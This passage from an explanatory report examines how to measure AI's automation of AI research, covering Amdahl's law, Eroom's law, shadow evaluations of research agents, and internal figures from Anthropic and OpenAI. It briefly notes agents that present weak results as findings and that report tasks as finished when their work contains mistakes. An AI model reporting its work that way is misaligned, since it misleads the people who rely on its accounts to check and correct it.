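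Cycle time has a similar problem, because a team could start the clock when somebody has an idea, when the code is ready or when the run begins. An agreed list of steps helps. Owen sorted his interviewees' work into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. An unexpected result can start a smaller cycle of hypothesis and experiment inside the larger one, so the steps do not follow a fixed order.

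Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a more detailed list. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI, and O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 US jobs down into tasks. O\*NET's tasks are too broad for this purpose. One task for computer scientists, for example, is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases and more than 60 tasks. Its "Run" phase covers monitoring experiments, keeping large groups of computers working, and keeping finished models available to users. A team that timed each phase separately could see whether AI had shortened the time spent writing experiments, waiting for results or analysing them.

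### Researchers' hours and numbers

Chan and colleagues suggest using AI software to classify what is on researchers' screens, in order to measure how they spend their time. The software would separate ordinary research work, such as coding, planning experiments and reading papers, from time spent instructing AI systems, checking their output and fixing their mistakes. Chan and colleagues would regard a large shift of hours into working with AI as strong evidence of automation.

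A shift in how researchers spend their time would be much weaker evidence of speed. Consider a researcher who used to write code for 20 hours a week and now writes it for 5 and reviews AI-written code for 15. AI has taken over most of the coding, but unless those 20 hours now produce more or better code, the researcher has gained nothing. Time-tracking software also cannot record what people think about away from their desks, or whether an hour of reviewing is more tiring than an hour of writing.

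The hours spent on a task are also a poor guide to its importance. Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, but their descriptions suggest that this takes little dedicated time. Engineering and debugging took far longer. Time-tracking software would therefore show a much larger change from automating debugging than from choosing better hypotheses.

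Headcount is simpler to collect, but people disagree about how AI should change it. Chan and colleagues treat a fall as a sign of automation, since fewer researchers could then do the same work. They also acknowledge that while AI can do only part of the job, people may become more valuable, giving companies reason to hire more of them. Total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so a growing workforce does not rule out heavy use of AI.

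The mix of staff may be more informative than the total. Toner and colleagues give the example of a company that lays off junior research engineers and hires research scientists, which would suggest that it expects to automate the engineers' work soon. This signal could still come late, because AI might sideline people well before the company changes its hiring. Chan and colleagues would also look for a widening gap between the most and least productive researchers, on the theory that some will use AI far better than others. They suggest measuring performance by salaries, code contributions or compute budgets, but these are poor measures of research quality.

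### Compute and capital's share of spending

Part of an AI company's compute goes to inference, which means running finished models. Inference for customers earns revenue, while internal inference includes running the coding and research agents that the company's staff use. Chan and colleagues would label every computing job by purpose and watch whether internal inference grows, especially relative to inference for customers. That comparison helps separate automation from the company's general growth.

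That comparison can also hide automation. Suppose internal inference rises from 10 units to 20 while customers' use rises from 40 to 120. The ratio of internal to external inference falls from 25% to 17%, although the company's researchers are using twice as much AI. Better software can also make internal use look smaller, for example if an agent needs half the compute for the same task. Toner and colleagues suggest a more specific comparison, between compute for experiments that people designed and compute for those that AI designed. This measure would show how far managers trust AI to decide what is worth testing.

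Capital's share of R&D spending applies to one company the idea that Nordhaus applied to whole economies. Chan and colleagues define it as

capital's share = compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100%

A laboratory that spends $700 million on compute and $300 million on staff has a capital share of 70%. If AI takes over work from people, the share should rise. But it would also rise, to 82%, if the laboratory doubled its compute budget to train a bigger model and nobody's job changed. If the price of compute halved instead and the laboratory bought the same amount, the share would drop to 54%, again without any change in who does the research.

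This matters because AI companies' compute budgets have grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million for 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. These figures do not separate research from other uses, and growth this large would probably have raised capital's share whether or not AI did any of the research. The measure is more useful alongside a breakdown of compute use, which shows whether the extra money went into training runs or AI agents.

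### Task success and human interventions

Task success is the share of tasks an AI system completes correctly, either on a benchmark or in real work. Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat, and they can give early warning because a model has to be capable of a task before anyone relies on it. But they leave out much of what makes research hard, such as vague goals and coordination between projects. Models may also have seen the answers in training, and the best models soon reach the maximum score.

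Existing benchmarks also cover the research process unevenly. Toner and colleagues arrange the work as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, then conducting experiments and coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership at the top. As of January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. Realistic tests at that level would need a company's code, data and records of past experiments. Companies keep this material secret, and any that is public may already be in the models' training data. Toner and colleagues propose timing how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs, as partial evidence of when it will reach the top.

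Success rates from real work avoid these problems, but they can hide progress because people change what they delegate. Suppose a company gives AI 100 one-hour tasks and it completes 60. A year later, the company gives a better model 50 one-hour tasks and 50 day-long tasks, and it completes 45 of the one-hour tasks and 15 of the day-long ones. The overall success rate is still 60%, although the model has improved a lot. A useful series would therefore report results separately by length and type of task. Toner and colleagues rate the size and sophistication of delegated tasks among the most valuable things to know.

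Counting human interventions shows how much supervision AI still needs. A company could log every time somebody corrects an agent, takes over its task or approves its next step. Task length also matters, because an agent that needs help twice per task has become far more independent if its tasks have grown from one hour to eight. A falling count may mean that the AI makes fewer mistakes or that people have stopped looking for them. Written rules about what an AI system may do without approval do not show which explanation is right because, as Chan and colleagues point out, approvals can be perfunctory and exceptions easy to get.

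Epoch AI combines both ideas in a rating. It scores each of its tasks from 0, where people do not use AI, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts under close direction, and at 4 it does most of the task while a person supervises and approves the result. Repeating the ratings every few months would show how the share of research tasks that AI can do changes over time. Epoch AI calls its current ratings quite subjective, and says that AI researchers may not need some of the tasks on the list, such as writing memos for colleagues. A simple share would also count a trivial task as much as a crucial one.

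### The data that outsiders lack

Companies publish few of these figures, and those they do publish are hard to compare. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would need to tell better research from more research. They ask for staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately, and for spending over time on experimental compute and on inference for research. They found no public data on spending on inference for research. They also want total R&D spending and a price index built by each company, because compute gets cheaper quickly and wages do not.

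An outsider could use these figures to estimate how fast research effort is growing. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of spending, which assumes that companies divide their budgets sensibly. Suppose staff make up 30% of spending and grow by 10%, experimental compute makes up 50% and grows by 40%, and inference makes up 20% and doubles. Total effort then grows by about 40%. Someone who knew only the headcount would estimate 10% growth and wrongly attribute the rest of the speed-up to better research.

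They would also like to know how easily compute can replace people. The ideal experiment would give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, but that is expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. If the answers were 10%, 20% and 100%, neither extra staff nor extra compute would help much without the other. The answers would only be guesses, but managers regularly make choices about staff and compute.

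Companies have reasons to skew their figures in either direction. Chan and colleagues worry that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Toner and colleagues point out that it might also release flattering figures to attract investors. Neither group thinks a single measure is enough, and Chan and colleagues want independent organisations to check what companies report.

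Even complete and honest data might not settle the argument about where AI research is heading. At the CSET workshop, some participants expected rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people, and others expected a plateau. Each side could explain away evidence for the other. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those expecting a plateau could see a lack of general intelligence, while those expecting rapid progress could see a software problem that somebody would soon fix. When AI took over more research tasks, those expecting rapid progress could see momentum, while the others could reply that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check.

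The most relevant of the seven CSET signs to this dispute is whether researchers keep finding that progress requires new kinds of work that AI cannot do. If they do, people will probably remain central to research even as AI takes over their old tasks. If they run out of such work, the sceptics' position becomes much harder to defend. But that evidence may arrive late. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could automate nearly all research tasks without speeding up research much, because a single remaining human task could limit the pace. If there were 60 tasks, automating the last one would raise the automated share by less than two percentage points, even if it greatly sped up research.

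## The view that faster steps need not mean faster discovery

People who doubt process measures apply Chan and colleagues' warning about a last human task to any step that stays slow. They think a rising iteration rate is weak evidence of faster discovery until someone knows which steps remain slow and how long they take.

### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic behind this view comes from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. The same reasoning applies to any process whose steps follow one another.

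Let a whole research cycle take one unit of time, and let p be the share taken up by one step. If that step becomes s times faster, it takes p / s instead of p, while everything else still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If a step that takes 40% of the cycle becomes 10 times faster, the cycle takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of its original time, which makes it 1.56 times faster. Even if the step took no time, the other 0.6 would remain, so speeding up this step alone can never make the cycle more than 1.67 times faster.

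After the first tenfold gain, the step takes up only about 6% of the cycle. A second tenfold gain would shorten the total from 0.64 to 0.604, making the cycle about 6% faster. Someone who logged only that step would record a tenfold gain both times.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies the law to AI research. It argues that if many bottlenecks remain and are hard to overcome, even a hundredfold speed-up in the parts that suit AI would bring only a small gain overall. The size of the gain depends on p. A hundredfold speed-up makes the cycle 1.66 times faster if p is 40%, but 9.2 times faster if p is 90%.

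### Research as a set of tasks

Amdahl's law assumes that the team keeps doing the same steps in the same proportions. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, drops that assumption. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones of the idea production function.) In the model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget among many research tasks. People can do all of the tasks, and machines, including microscopes as well as AI, can do some.

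Three quantities then determine how much machines speed up progress. They are the share of tasks that machines perform (γ), their average cost advantage over people at those tasks (C), and the strength of bottlenecks (θ), meaning how badly a shortage of one task holds back the others. In the strictest case, each unit of progress requires a fixed amount of every task. Jones's equation for the rate of progress then implies

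gain in progress per dollar = 1 / ((1 − γ) + γ / C)

This is Amdahl's law with cost in place of time. When bottlenecks are milder, a team can partly make up for a scarce task by doing more of a cheap one, such as by running more simulations and fewer laboratory tests. The table shows the full equation's results for both cases, compared with a laboratory where people do everything.

| Share of tasks done by machines | Machines' cost advantage | Gain with the strictest bottlenecks | Gain with milder bottlenecks (θ = −1) |
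|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 times | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |
| 40% | 100 times | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 40% | Unlimited | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times | 6.8 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 9.2 times | 28 times |
| 90% | Unlimited | 10 times | 100 times |

When machines do 40% of the tasks, even unlimited ability at those tasks does not triple the rate of progress. When they do 90%, the result depends heavily on θ, which is hard to measure. One attempt to estimate how well compute can replace researchers in AI companies was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

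Jones also calculates that if machines take 30% of the research budget, making them 10% more productive speeds up progress by about 3%. As machines get better at the same tasks, their share of the budget falls because the laboratory spends less on those tasks. In the strictest case, with 40% of tasks done by machines, that share drops from 40% to 6% as their cost advantage grows from nothing to tenfold. Further improvements then matter little until machines take over new tasks. Capital's share of R&D spending is also harder to use as a sign of automation, since better AI can lower it.

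### Eroom's law

Between 1950 and 2010, many of the activities that drug companies rely on became far more efficient, but drug discovery as a whole became less so. In an essay for the OECD, the industry analyst Scannell compares the gains to Moore's law and notes that DNA sequencing improved even faster than computer chips. Over the same period, the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of R&D, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold, halving about every nine years. In 2012 Scannell and three colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards.

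They proposed four explanations:

- New drugs have to improve on the ones doctors already prescribe, many of which are good and cheap.
- Regulators have become more demanding.
- Companies tended to respond to competition by adding staff and money.
- The industry came to rely too heavily on basic biology and fast screening.

*Scannell et al. 2012 Nature Rev Drug Discov* (2021), a reader's summary of that 2012 paper, explains the last of these as a shift towards "target-based screening" while knowledge of disease remained incomplete. A company using this method picks a molecule in the body that it believes matters in a disease, then tests huge numbers of compounds to see which act on it. If the company has picked the wrong molecule, faster testing only produces more compounds that fail in patients.

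Scannell has since focused on this problem. According to the National Academies' *A Conversation with Dr. Jack Scannell, CEO of Etheros Pharmaceuticals Corp*, the main bottleneck may be how well lab tests and disease models predict what happens in people.

A made-up example shows why a screening test's accuracy can matter more than its speed. Suppose one compound in 10,000 would work in patients, and the test picks out half of the compounds that work but also 1% of those that don't. Testing 10,000 compounds then yields about 100 duds and, on average, half a working drug. If a company can try only ten candidates a year in patients, it will find a working drug about once every 20 years. Screening ten times as many compounds would not shorten the wait, because the proportion of duds among the candidates would stay the same. Reducing the share of duds that pass the test from 1% to 0.1% would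 cut the wait to about two years.

Faster screening may have helped despite Eroom's law, the long decline in new drugs approved per dollar of research spending. Stricter regulation and better existing drugs would have raised the cost of each new drug anyway, and that cost might have risen further without the new tools. The decline also ended around 2010. Scannell and other analysts reported in 2020 that approvals per dollar had since risen modestly, and attributed much of the rise to better information about the biology of disease. The length of clinical trials is a separate constraint.

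Software has no equivalent of a clinical trial. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, argues that AI can repeat almost every stage of software development, including testing, thousands of times without doing anything in the physical world. AI research is mostly software too, but its larger experiments compete for scarce compute.

### Growth spurts and narrow abilities

A fully digital process can still have parts that AI does not improve. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system whose training depends on two sets of algorithms, only one of which AI helps to improve. Algorithmic efficiency, A, measures how little training compute a company needs to reach a given level of AI ability. If both parts are necessary and their compute costs add up, then

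1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A₁ is the efficiency of the part that AI does not improve, and A₂ is the efficiency of the part that it does. If both start at 2, overall efficiency is 1. If AI then triples A₂ every year, overall efficiency rises by 50% in the first year, 20% in the second and 7% in the third, and it can never exceed 2. The team working on the second part would report a tripling every year, while the efficiency of the whole system grew quickly at first and then almost stopped growing.

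The formula is Amdahl's law again, with compute in place of time. Cunningham and colleagues add that a spurt can also end because the improving part has a natural limit. If the low-level code on a chip already runs at half of its maximum efficiency, that efficiency can at most double.

People who hold this view expect AI to help most where checking a result is cheap, such as when reducing the cost of running a finished model. Testing a new model design costs much more, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

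Their distinction between narrow and broad abilities also depends on how easily work can be checked. Narrow abilities are those AI needs to improve its own algorithms, and broad abilities are those that raise economic output. AI could keep getting better at optimising algorithms, and at other easily checked work such as coding and parts of mathematics, without improving as much at work that is harder to check. The feedback loop behind self-sustaining acceleration needs only the narrow abilities, so it could run for some time with little effect on GDP.

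For example, algorithmic efficiency might double once in the first year, twice in the second and four times in the third. If the first doubling raises broad ability by 10%, each doubling in the second year raises it by 5%, and each in the third raises it by 2.5%, broad ability still grows by only about 10% a year, even though a measure of algorithmic efficiency would show sharp acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues call the clean division between the two a strong simplification. They consider it possible that a narrow system trying to raise its benchmark scores would discover a much better way for AI to learn, and that progress could then spread quickly to broad abilities.

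### Picking the low apples

Growth spurts could also come from AI running out of easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while AI agents are cheaper and faster but reach only those below a certain height. The share of apples still on the tree is

λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

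λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach. The x terms are spending on people (H) and agents (A), and the r terms are how fast each finds apples. Only the first part of the expression, the low apples, shrinks when a company spends more on agents.

If half of the apples are within reach and one run of the agent picks 86% of those, 57% of all the apples remain. A human researcher might take a month to pick as many. A second month of human work would leave 32%, but a second run of the agent would leave 51%. Two agents can therefore pick far fewer apples than two people, even when one agent picks as many as one person.

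The usual models of AI-assisted research predict a lasting increase in the rate of progress. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, each new generation of agents produces a one-time jump, after which human researchers continue at their old rate from a better starting point. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother than that, because companies release models often, human discoveries create new openings for agents, and AI also helps people do their own work. Progress could even become self-sustaining if each jump extended what the next generation of agents could do by more than the previous jump did.

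Their evidence is from early 2026, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent spend about two days trying to speed up the training of a small language model. It tested about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11% faster. Few human researchers could test 350 changes a day, so from the iteration rate alone one would expect a far larger gain. Karpathy had missed these improvements himself, but did not consider them groundbreaking.

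A public competition to train a similar model as fast as possible allows a comparison between AI-assisted and human work. Two of the contributions made with AI cut training time by around 1% each, by using faster library code and by merging two operations on the chip. People in the competition devised Muon, a new training method that cut the time by 21% and that developers now use to train several large AI models.

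Cunningham and Shetty, reading such results very loosely, give two figures for what agents could add to a well-optimised algorithm in March 2026, the equivalent of a week and of a month of professional work. They define a "low apple" as a discovery that agents can reach, so their model does not predict which discoveries later AI models will be unable to reach.

### The shadow evaluations

Work on most research questions, unlike program optimisation, is not easy to score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces "shadow evaluations", in which an AI agent gets the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

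The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about whether changing a language model's weights could control its personality traits. The other was about how to raise an alert when a model for analysing tables became less accurate on new data. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 of model credit, separate computing power for experiments, and access to the web.

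The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They had found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but thought little of what the agents did with them. Kirgis and colleagues studied the logs and identified five failures:

- **Judging what is good enough.** The agents dropped promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and presented the negative results as findings.
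- **Solving problems creatively.** They went through some fifteen rounds of review by an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. They responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
- **Starting again.** One agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours. It had over 100 hours left, but spent them on a paper arguing that the alarm was impossible.
- **Using the budget.** Both left more than half of their credit unspent. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
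- **Following instructions.** Both exceeded the page limit, which would have disqualified the papers at the conference.

The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing setups and reviewed the literature with almost no human help. Nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix. A company that tracked only experiments per day or engineering tasks completed would have rated the week as excellent.

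Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on the second paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. The new agent made many of the same mistakes, although it spent its $3,000 too quickly, in just over two days. The repeated mistakes make it less likely that the first setup caused the failures.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. No human researcher attempted the questions in six days, and the original authors had taken much longer and used far more computing power. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they could not just report that they had failed.

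The core team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They tried to offset this by including collaborators with other views and publishing the reviews. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had restricted that model's abilities in AI research, and newer models have come out since. The results are good evidence that agents in mid-2026 were much better at engineering than at judging research, but weak evidence about how long that gap will last.

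### Can money and small steps overcome bottlenecks?

Some of the same researchers do not think a bottleneck alone rules out faster discovery. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. They think people who object that clinical trials will hold back AI-designed drugs have identified the right problem and should then ask how to make trials faster.

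Amdahl's law gives companies a reason to speed up the steps that are still slow. In the first example, halving the time of another step that took 30% of the cycle would have saved 15% of the total. Once the accelerated step is shorter, the same improvement saves 23% of the remaining cycle time, so money and talent should move towards the slow steps. The economic model of Cunningham and colleagues includes a similar effect, where more capable AI raises revenue that pays for more compute and data.

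AI can also reduce the number of slow steps. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, argues that this depends on how ideas relate to one another. If the values of similar ideas are related, AI can learn from past results which ideas to test next. Otherwise, only testing can find the good ones, and AI is no help. A laboratory that needed six slow tests per discovery instead of twelve would make discoveries twice as fast, even if each test took as long as before. In that case, the cycle time of a test would understate the improvement.

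Another reply is that most progress comes from small steps, so agents may not need to produce conference-quality papers to matter. In the competition that led to Muon, training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.4 over 77 records, an average cut of about 4% per record. Muon was one of the deepest ideas, yet it accounts for only about a fifteenth of the total improvement, measured in percentage terms. But this kind of count understates the contribution of deep ideas, because later records sometimes built on them. The two AI contributions were also well below the average. Kirgis and colleagues concede that faster AI research may not depend on the open-ended skills they tested.

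Investment removes some bottlenecks much faster than others. Drug companies had strong reasons to find better ways of predicting what works in patients, yet output per dollar fell for six decades before recovering slightly. AI companies can add compute much more quickly, but that may not improve an agent's judgement. In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that human experts later found, which suggests that companies could use such reviews to train better agents. But both papers were poor, so the test could not show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

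## Code, experiments and agent hours inside AI companies

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published some of the internal figures that outsiders had been asking for. Both reported steep rises in code and in the use of AI agents, but warned that research had probably not sped up as much as these figures suggest. The shadow evaluations showed that agents can run many experiments without producing good research.

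### Eight times the code

Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The article's introduction instead gives the baseline as 2021–2025. The two versions cannot both be exact, because output per engineer stayed flat until 2024 and rose during 2025.

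Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed the chart behind the figure. Output had reached 2.5 times the old level by the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times by the first quarter of 2026. The chart plots the average across everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so a few people who run many agents could raise it well above a typical engineer's output.

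Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging in May 2026, up from a few per cent before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. If Claude wrote exactly 80%, the remaining 20% per engineer would still be 1.6 times the total an engineer used to merge. But engineers probably don't write more code by hand than before, because the remainder includes automatically generated code and some of Claude's work that Anthropic's tracking missed.

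Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because counting lines of code ignores quality. Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of labour, because it probably wouldn't have assigned anyone to the job.

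Anthropic reports that human review of the extra code has become a new bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts when writing code gets much faster. An AI reviewer now reads every proposed change first. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Claude's website.

### Success on real tasks

Anthropic sorts its staff's coding sessions with Claude by difficulty and tracks how many succeed. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer is not sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In one such case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another, found the debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says the work would normally have taken two to three days.

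A separate copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. The judge may share the agent's blind spots, and changes in workload can also affect the success rate. But over the previous year, Anthropic's staff corrected Claude and took over from it less and less, which fits the trend if they were checking as carefully as before.

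Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's code, but another of the company's measures suggests that it has automated far less of the research. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. No task that Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

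### The fixed speed test

Success rates in daily work depend on which tasks people give the model. Anthropic avoids this problem by giving every new model the same task. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again.

In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

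The multiples depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as gains in real training. Karpathy's agent achieved a far smaller gain on code he had already tuned. The test is better evidence of how fast Claude is improving at this one kind of work, because the task stays the same from model to model.

People and AI working together on such a task may gain less from a better model. In a small pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a training script with one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

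Anthropic has also tested Claude on the less tightly defined problem of whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score runs from 0%, where the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, to 100%, where it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

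### Choosing the next step

Research depends on choosing the right experiments as well as running them well. To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic looked through its researchers' sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

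Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, each percentage has a standard error of about four points, so only Mythos Preview's result is clearly better than chance.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so this result does not show that Claude has better research judgement than the company's staff. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At rates of 64% and 20%, Claude would make the better choice more than half the time only if the researcher was heading for a detour in over two-thirds of the moments in a normal week, and nobody has published the real proportion.

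The comparison between models is more reliable, since they were all tested on the same 129 moments. The improvement suggests that later versions of Claude would more often identify a detour in advance. A team could benefit from that even if its researchers still made most decisions.

### Agent hours and spending at OpenAI

In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI reports that as of mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time.

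*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), a Fortune article, describes this as more than three days of "research output" for every day that people work. But running time is an input, so an agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug adds as much to the total as one that fixes it in eight hours, and an agent that fixes it in four adds half as much.

By October each researcher was using 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae. The August figure of 3.1 was per human workday, so the two are not directly comparable. Assuming a five-day work week, 5.7 per calendar day is about 40 a week, or 8 per human workday, which would be about a 2.6-fold rise in two months.

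Spending rose even faster for the median researcher. The dollar amounts are what OpenAI would charge customers for this use, not its own costs. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the September figures for comparison.

| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | Researcher at the 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | More than $600 | More than $7,000 |
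| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

A switch to a more expensive model would raise these amounts even if the agents did no more work. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The tracking misses some of their use of agents.

The increases are smaller for measures closer to research. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that agent output for the typical member of the research staff had grown 124-fold since December, but code per contributor only several-fold from its level before 2025. The starting dates differ, but a gap this wide suggests that much of what agents produce never becomes merged code.

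### More experiments, and more compute to run them

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. People who trust process measures would most like to see this iteration rate. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI concedes that its compute had also grown significantly.

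Suppose a team of 10 runs 100 experiments a month, as many as its compute allows. If the company doubles the compute, the team may run 200 without any help from AI. If agents write the experiments faster but compute stays the same, the team may still run only 100. To separate the effect of agents from the effect of compute, OpenAI would have to publish experiments per unit of compute as well as per person, along with the size of the experiments.

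Total activity can hide a change in the research. In August, OpenAI found early signs that its new model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities, and restricted work on it to more secure systems. In the following week, the computing power used for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models used about 85% of the freed computing power, so total use barely changed, even though researchers had turned to their second-choice projects.

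A drop in researchers' requests for help from colleagues is better evidence that agents save time. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where colleagues could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Posts in one of the main technical help channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. Not having to wait for a colleague could shorten the research cycle, but OpenAI has not published by how much.

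### Which tasks the agents finish

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports that agents' success rate at completing research tasks on their own rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The rates vary widely by type of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same data, adds figures for two specific tasks, and TechRadar adds three figures for broader categories.

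| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

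OpenAI uses an AI classifier to estimate whether tasks succeeded. In the September analysis, the classifier also estimated how long each task would take a person, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not explain all of the improvement from March to October.

In the six months covered by the September analysis, people intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Agents sometimes report a task as finished when their work contains mistakes that take considerable effort to correct.

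Whether an agent with a 46% success rate saves time depends on how long its results take to check. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and a researcher has to redo it from scratch whenever the agent fails. If checking takes half an hour, the average time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours, a 1.4-fold speed-up. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average is 3.1 hours, slightly longer than doing the task without the agent.

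This makes high reliability valuable, but the agents are highly reliable only on short tasks. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate already allows for vague instructions and faulty tools. Naam notes that benchmark projections give time horizons more than 30 times as long. Real tasks are messier, and benchmark times assume a generally skilled programmer, who may be much slower than a specialist who knows the company's code.

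### Who had the main ideas

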